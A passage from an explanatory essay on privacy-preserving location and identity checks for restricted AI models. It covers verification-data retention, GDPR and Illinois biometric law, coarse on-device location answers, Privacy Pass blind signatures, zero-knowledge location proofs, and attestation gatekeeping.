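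For identity checks on Claude, Persona stores the document and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as during an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic's policy gives no retention period for documents, selfies or facial geometry, and that a spokesperson did not supply one. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, says the images are deleted immediately after processing. Early deletion matters because people whose facial data is stolen can't change their face as they would a password.

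Anthropic says it shares verification data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only when valid legal process requires it. Its general privacy policy is broader. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the policy has since July 8 allowed disclosure to authorities when Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, including to enforce its own terms. Users who submit a passport would want to know that the stricter rule applies to their verification data.

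Flags can also extend how long a provider keeps a user's chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company normally removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a consumer deletes it. If automated systems flag the chat as breaking the Usage Policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. It is unclear whether a flag about location alone would lead to longer retention.

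Follow-up checks may collect data mainly from honest users. In the earlier example of a million accounts, if the provider demanded a passport from everyone the first check flagged, it would store more than two passports from permitted users for every one from a violator.

### What the law requires

The EU's **General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** applies to an American provider that offers its service to people in the EU (Article 3(2)). Locations, device identifiers and IP addresses usually count as personal data, so the provider needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. Compliance with a legal obligation is one, but Article 6(3) limits it to obligations under EU or member-state law, so a US export order would not qualify. The provider would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), and show that the check is necessary and that users' interests do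 not outweigh its own.

Article 5 requires a company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. A country rule doesn't depend on a street address, so a provider that stored exact coordinates would have to explain why it wasn't enough to record whether the user was in a permitted country. Under Article 13, the provider must tell people why it collects their data and how long it will keep the data, or at least how it decides how long.

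The rules are stricter for face scans. Article 9 generally forbids companies from processing biometric data to identify someone, and the most likely exception is explicit consent, which must be freely given. A subscriber who has to choose between a face scan and losing a paid account can argue that their consent was not freely given. The provider would have a stronger case if it offered an alternative, such as having a person inspect the document.

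Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Anthropic's policy says it makes no such decisions. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, so staff are unlikely to have examined most of them closely. The policy's statement may still be correct if losing a Claude account does not usually have a significant enough effect, but a freelancer who depended on the account could dispute that. A brief human review might not be enough to take a ban outside Article 22. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

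Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, requires consent to read information from a user's device unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026) accuses Anthropic of breaking the GDPR, but Article 5(3) is probably harder for a hidden check to satisfy. It applies even when the information is not personal data, and users can't consent to a check they don't know about. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed the time-zone setting among the data that devices send, but giving users notice does not meet the requirement for consent. Anthropic could argue that the exception applies because preventing abuse is part of running the service, but European regulators have usually read the exception more narrowly, from the user's point of view.

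In the United States, the strictest rules on face scans come from the states. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. It excludes photographs, so it may cover the template that software makes from a selfie but not the stored selfie itself. Section 15(a) requires a company to publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Section 15(b) requires the company to explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and to obtain a written release.

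Under section 20, individuals can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. A provider that negligently scanned 10,000 people in Illinois without a release could still owe $10 million. Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue.

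Typing is a borderline case of biometric data. The Illinois definition does not mention it, while the GDPR's includes behaviour that can identify a person. An employer that measures only the delay on each keystroke may avoid the stricter rules, but they would probably apply to one that builds a profile to recognise an employee's typing.

### Coarse answers from the device

A provider can collect less location data by having the device check whether it is in a permitted country. Suppose the provider's phone app contains a map of those countries' borders. When the provider sends a fresh challenge, the app gets the phone's position and tests whether it falls inside one of the borders. The app then deletes the coordinates and, if the phone is inside, uses its attested key to sign the word "inside", the challenge and the time.

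The app also has to allow for error in the position, so it should answer "inside" only if the distance to the border is greater than that error could be. If the position may be wrong by 500 metres, someone in Detroit who lives 400 metres from the border would get "uncertain" and need another kind of check.

The provider must not be able to choose a new region for each question. The United States covers about 9.8 million square kilometres. If each question halved the area where the user could be, 20 answers would narrow it to

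9,800,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 9 square kilometres

Fixing the map in the attested app prevents this, provided that users or outside auditors can inspect the app.

Apple already uses a similar method to decide which iPhones may install other companies' app stores, which EU law requires it to allow. The phone determines whether it is eligible and sends Apple only the result. A provider could build the same kind of test into its own app.

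Without coordinates, the provider can no longer notice that 50 supposedly unrelated phones are in the same flat, or that a phone jumped from Seattle to Miami in ten minutes. It also can't re-examine a phone's coordinates in an appeal. These losses are fairly small under a country rule, and false radio signals would give the app a wrong location whether or not it reported coordinates. The privacy gain is also limited, because the user's IP address may still show roughly which city they are in.

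### Anonymous credentials

A coarse answer signed with a permanent key still lets the provider recognise the device. Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2024, avoids this by separating the company that checks a device from the company that accepts the result. One version uses a blind signature, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it. The issuer has a public key, made up of the numbers n and e, and a private number d. Leaving out some padding, it works as follows:

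1. The phone creates a random token and computes its hash, m. It then picks a random number r and sends the issuer m′ = m × rᵉ mod n.
2. An attester, which the issuer trusts, checks the phone. For a restricted model, this check could include its location.
3. If the phone passes, the issuer returns s′ = (m′)ᵈ mod n, which equals mᵈ × r mod n.
4. The phone divides by r and obtains s = mᵈ mod n, a valid signature on the token.
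5. The phone gives the token and s to the AI provider. The provider checks that sᵉ mod n equals m and that nobody has used the token before.

The issuer saw only m′, and because r was random, it could learn nothing about m from m′. Even if the issuer and the AI provider compared their records, they could not tell from the numbers which phone had received which token. They might still guess from the timing if few people used the system.

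This technology is in wide use. Apple introduced it in 2022 as Private Access Tokens, which let people on its devices skip some of the puzzles that websites use to stop bots. Those tokens verify the device but not its location, so a provider would need an attester that also checked location. Subscribers would gain less privacy than anonymous visitors because they log in and pay under an account. The token would hide which device they used and exactly where it was, but the provider would still know whose account it was.

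Unlinkable tokens weaken enforcement mainly because they are easy to lend or sell. A phone in Chicago can pass the location check, collect tokens and send them to someone in Minsk, and nothing in the tokens connects them to that phone. The provider can prevent stockpiling by requiring each token to answer a fresh challenge, but the phone in Chicago can still fetch one whenever the person in Minsk needs it.

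Limiting the number of tokens per device helps only partly. Suppose the limit is 1,000 a day, so that developers can run coding agents, and an ordinary subscriber uses 10. That subscriber could sell the other 990 to 99 more people, each using 10. If the provider caught one of the buyers, it could not tell from the token which phone to block.

A pseudonym for each provider would be a reasonable compromise. The TPM standard includes Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device sign under a name that stays the same for one service but differs between services. An AI provider could see that 200 accounts used one device and block it, but could not match that device with another company's records. The person in Toronto with two accounts would have less privacy than with Privacy Pass, because the provider could link the accounts. But for a provider worried about resale, being able to count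 the accounts on each device is probably worth that loss.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of location

A device can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is inside the country without disclosing its coordinates. In their draft, Krishnan and colleagues recommend such proofs for users' devices, where exact coordinates may be personal data, but consider them unnecessary for servers in known data centres.

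In this design, the device takes a position from its sensor and feeds it into a circuit, a fixed series of arithmetic steps that tests whether a point is inside the boundary. The device produces a proof from this calculation and places it in an online store. The device's TPM then signs its usual statement, with a hash of the proof in place of a hash of the position. The verifier downloads the proof, confirms that it matches the signed hash, and checks both the proof and the signature. If the download fails, the verifier must reject the evidence.

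A zero-knowledge proof of location is not enough for enforcement by itself, because it shows only that the device has some coordinates inside the United States, which anyone can look up. The provider must also trust the attested program to use the sensor's real reading. If the provider trusts the program to do that, it could also trust the program to compare the position with a map and sign "inside". The proof therefore adds little to a coarse answer from the same program.

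A location proof would be more useful if a third party vouched for the position. For example, a mobile operator could sign a phone's coordinates, and the phone could prove that the signed coordinates were inside the country without showing them to the AI provider. The provider would trust the operator for the coordinates and check the proof mathematically. The operator already knows roughly where the phone is, so the user would reveal little new information.

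Speed is no longer the main obstacle to zero-knowledge location proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Location Privacy via Accurate Floating-Point SNARKs* (Ernstberger, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that let one person prove in 0.26 seconds whether they were near another. Correctness is harder to guarantee. Krishnan and colleagues warn that a mistake in the boundary circuit, such as a rounding error, would produce proofs that are mathematically valid but wrong, and they require an independent audit.

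The provider loses the same evidence as with a coarse answer. Under the draft, each statement also includes the TPM's attestation key, so a provider that received a statement every day would recognise the device each time, though it would not learn the user's coordinates. To hide both the coordinates and the device's identity, a designer would have to combine the proof with an anonymous credential, which would bring back the problem of lending.

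### VPN users and gatekeepers

Some people use a VPN for their safety. An exile in Warsaw who criticises the Belarusian government may not want any company to hold a record of their home address. Someone in Ohio may be hiding from a violent former partner. Both are in permitted countries, so a provider that blocks VPNs makes them give up either the VPN or the model. An attested app that reports only a coarse location would let them keep the VPN on. A reply-time test probably would not, because routing traffic through the VPN adds delay. Neither method would help a dissident in Minsk, because the rule excludes users there.

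Attestation also gives a few companies more influence over which devices people can use. Apple and Google decide which phones pass their checks. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security and privacy, does not pass the higher levels of Google's Play Integrity because Google has not certified it. On PCs, Microsoft signs the start-up software that most machines accept by default, including the software that starts many versions of Linux. A provider can choose its own approved values for a TPM, but each extra system costs money to support, so it may accept only the most common systems. If Anthropic required Play Integrity, Google, which competes with Anthropic, would help decide who could use Claude.

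These concerns helped to defeat Web Environment Integrity, which Google engineers proposed in July 2023. A website would have asked the browser for a statement about the software and device, and an attester such as Google Play would have signed it. The engineers wanted to help websites distinguish people from bots without tracking users. Mozilla opposed the proposal, and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers criticised it. Critics feared that websites would turn away people who used unapproved browsers or operating systems, or who blocked advertisements.

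The engineers had considered a safeguard called a holdback, under which browsers would sometimes withhold the statement at random so that no website could require it. A website could still estimate how much of its traffic came from bots, but a provider that had to refuse every unverified user would also lock out permitted ones. With a 5% holdback, a service with a million permitted users would lock out 50,000 of them. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower system for media embedded in Android apps.

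Apple's Private Access Tokens had also relied on device attestation but drew much less protest, probably in part because a person without a token could usually solve a puzzle instead. A provider of a restricted model could reduce the same fear by accepting several kinds of proof, such as an employer's confirmation or an in-person identity check, though violators could try to exploit each one.

### The case for stronger checks on the most dangerous models

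Protecting privacy also makes misuse harder to detect. In a June letter, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic finds such campaigns largely by linking accounts. If every account had presented unlinkable credentials and Anthropic had kept no other identifiers, it would have had much less information for linking them.

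The stakes are higher for a model such as Mythos 5, because one user who obtained attack code from it could harm thousands of people. Strong checks can also keep a model available. During the June shutdown, many American users might have preferred showing a passport to losing access.

The loss of privacy is also easier to justify when it affects few people. The users of such a model are mostly professionals at vetted organisations, who know the conditions before they apply. A provider could reasonably check their identity documents once, delete the images, and require them to sign every request with a registered device. These requirements would be much harder to justify for millions of people who use an ordinary chatbot for recipes and homework.

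A provider may need less data than it first asked for, even for dangerous models. From June 9, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Business customers objected, and less than three months later the company dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 (CX Today, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). A month before Anthropic dropped the requirement, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to monitor the use of its most capable models without keeping customers' prompts or the answers.
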